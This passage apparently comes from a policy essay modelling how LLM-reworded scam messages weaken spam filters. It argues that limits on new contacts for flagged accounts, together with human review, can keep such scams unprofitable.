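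Language models weaken this deterrent because they can lower $p$ and they keep $c$ small. In Josten and Weis's test without headers, SpamAssassin caught only 26% of the reworded spam. At that rate, the multiplier is 1.3 even if 90% of users have the filter. Rewriting a message cost about 0.17 cents in the same study, so a multiplier of 5.3 raises the cost to only 0.9 cents per delivered message. If one delivered message in 10,000 leads to a loss of $5,000, each delivered message is worth 50 cents to the scammer, and a filter would have to stop more than 99.6% of the messages to make the scam unprofitable.

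Accounts are a better target because a model can't generate phone numbers. If an account costs $A$ and can reach $m$ strangers before a cap or a ban stops it, the cost per delivered message becomes

$$\frac{A/m + c}{1-pq}$$

The table prices an account at $70, the low end of what scam-compound insiders said a dating or social media profile often cost, and at $5, an invented figure in case accounts become much cheaper. The last column assumes the 5.3 multiplier.

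| Cost of an account | Strangers reached per account | Cost per message sent | Cost per message delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Any number | 0.17 cents | 0.9 cents |
| $5 | 150 | 3.5 cents | 18 cents |
| $5 | 15 | 34 cents | $1.76 |
| $70 | 150 | 47 cents | $2.47 |
| $70 | 15 | $4.67 | $24.57 |

If the scam takes in 50 cents per delivered message, it stays profitable in the first two rows and loses money in the others. A filter alone no longer deters this scam, but a filter combined with a limit on new contacts can, even if accounts cost only $5. The result depends heavily on the takings figure, which is invented. If one message in 1,000 led a victim to lose $5,000, only the last row would be unprofitable.

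A service could respond to an uncertain graph flag by limiting how many new chats the sender can start. For example, it could allow ordinary accounts 150 new chats a month and flagged accounts 15, about the number of requests after which SybilEdge's scores became reliable. A recruiter flagged by mistake would keep the account and every existing conversation, and could ask for the original limit back. A scammer with flagged accounts would need ten times as many of them to reach the same number of people each month.

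A cap doesn't protect the people who have already answered, and in a conversational scam those are the ones about to lose money. To protect them, the service should move the flagged account to the front of the queue for human review and show a warning in the account's open chats in the meantime.
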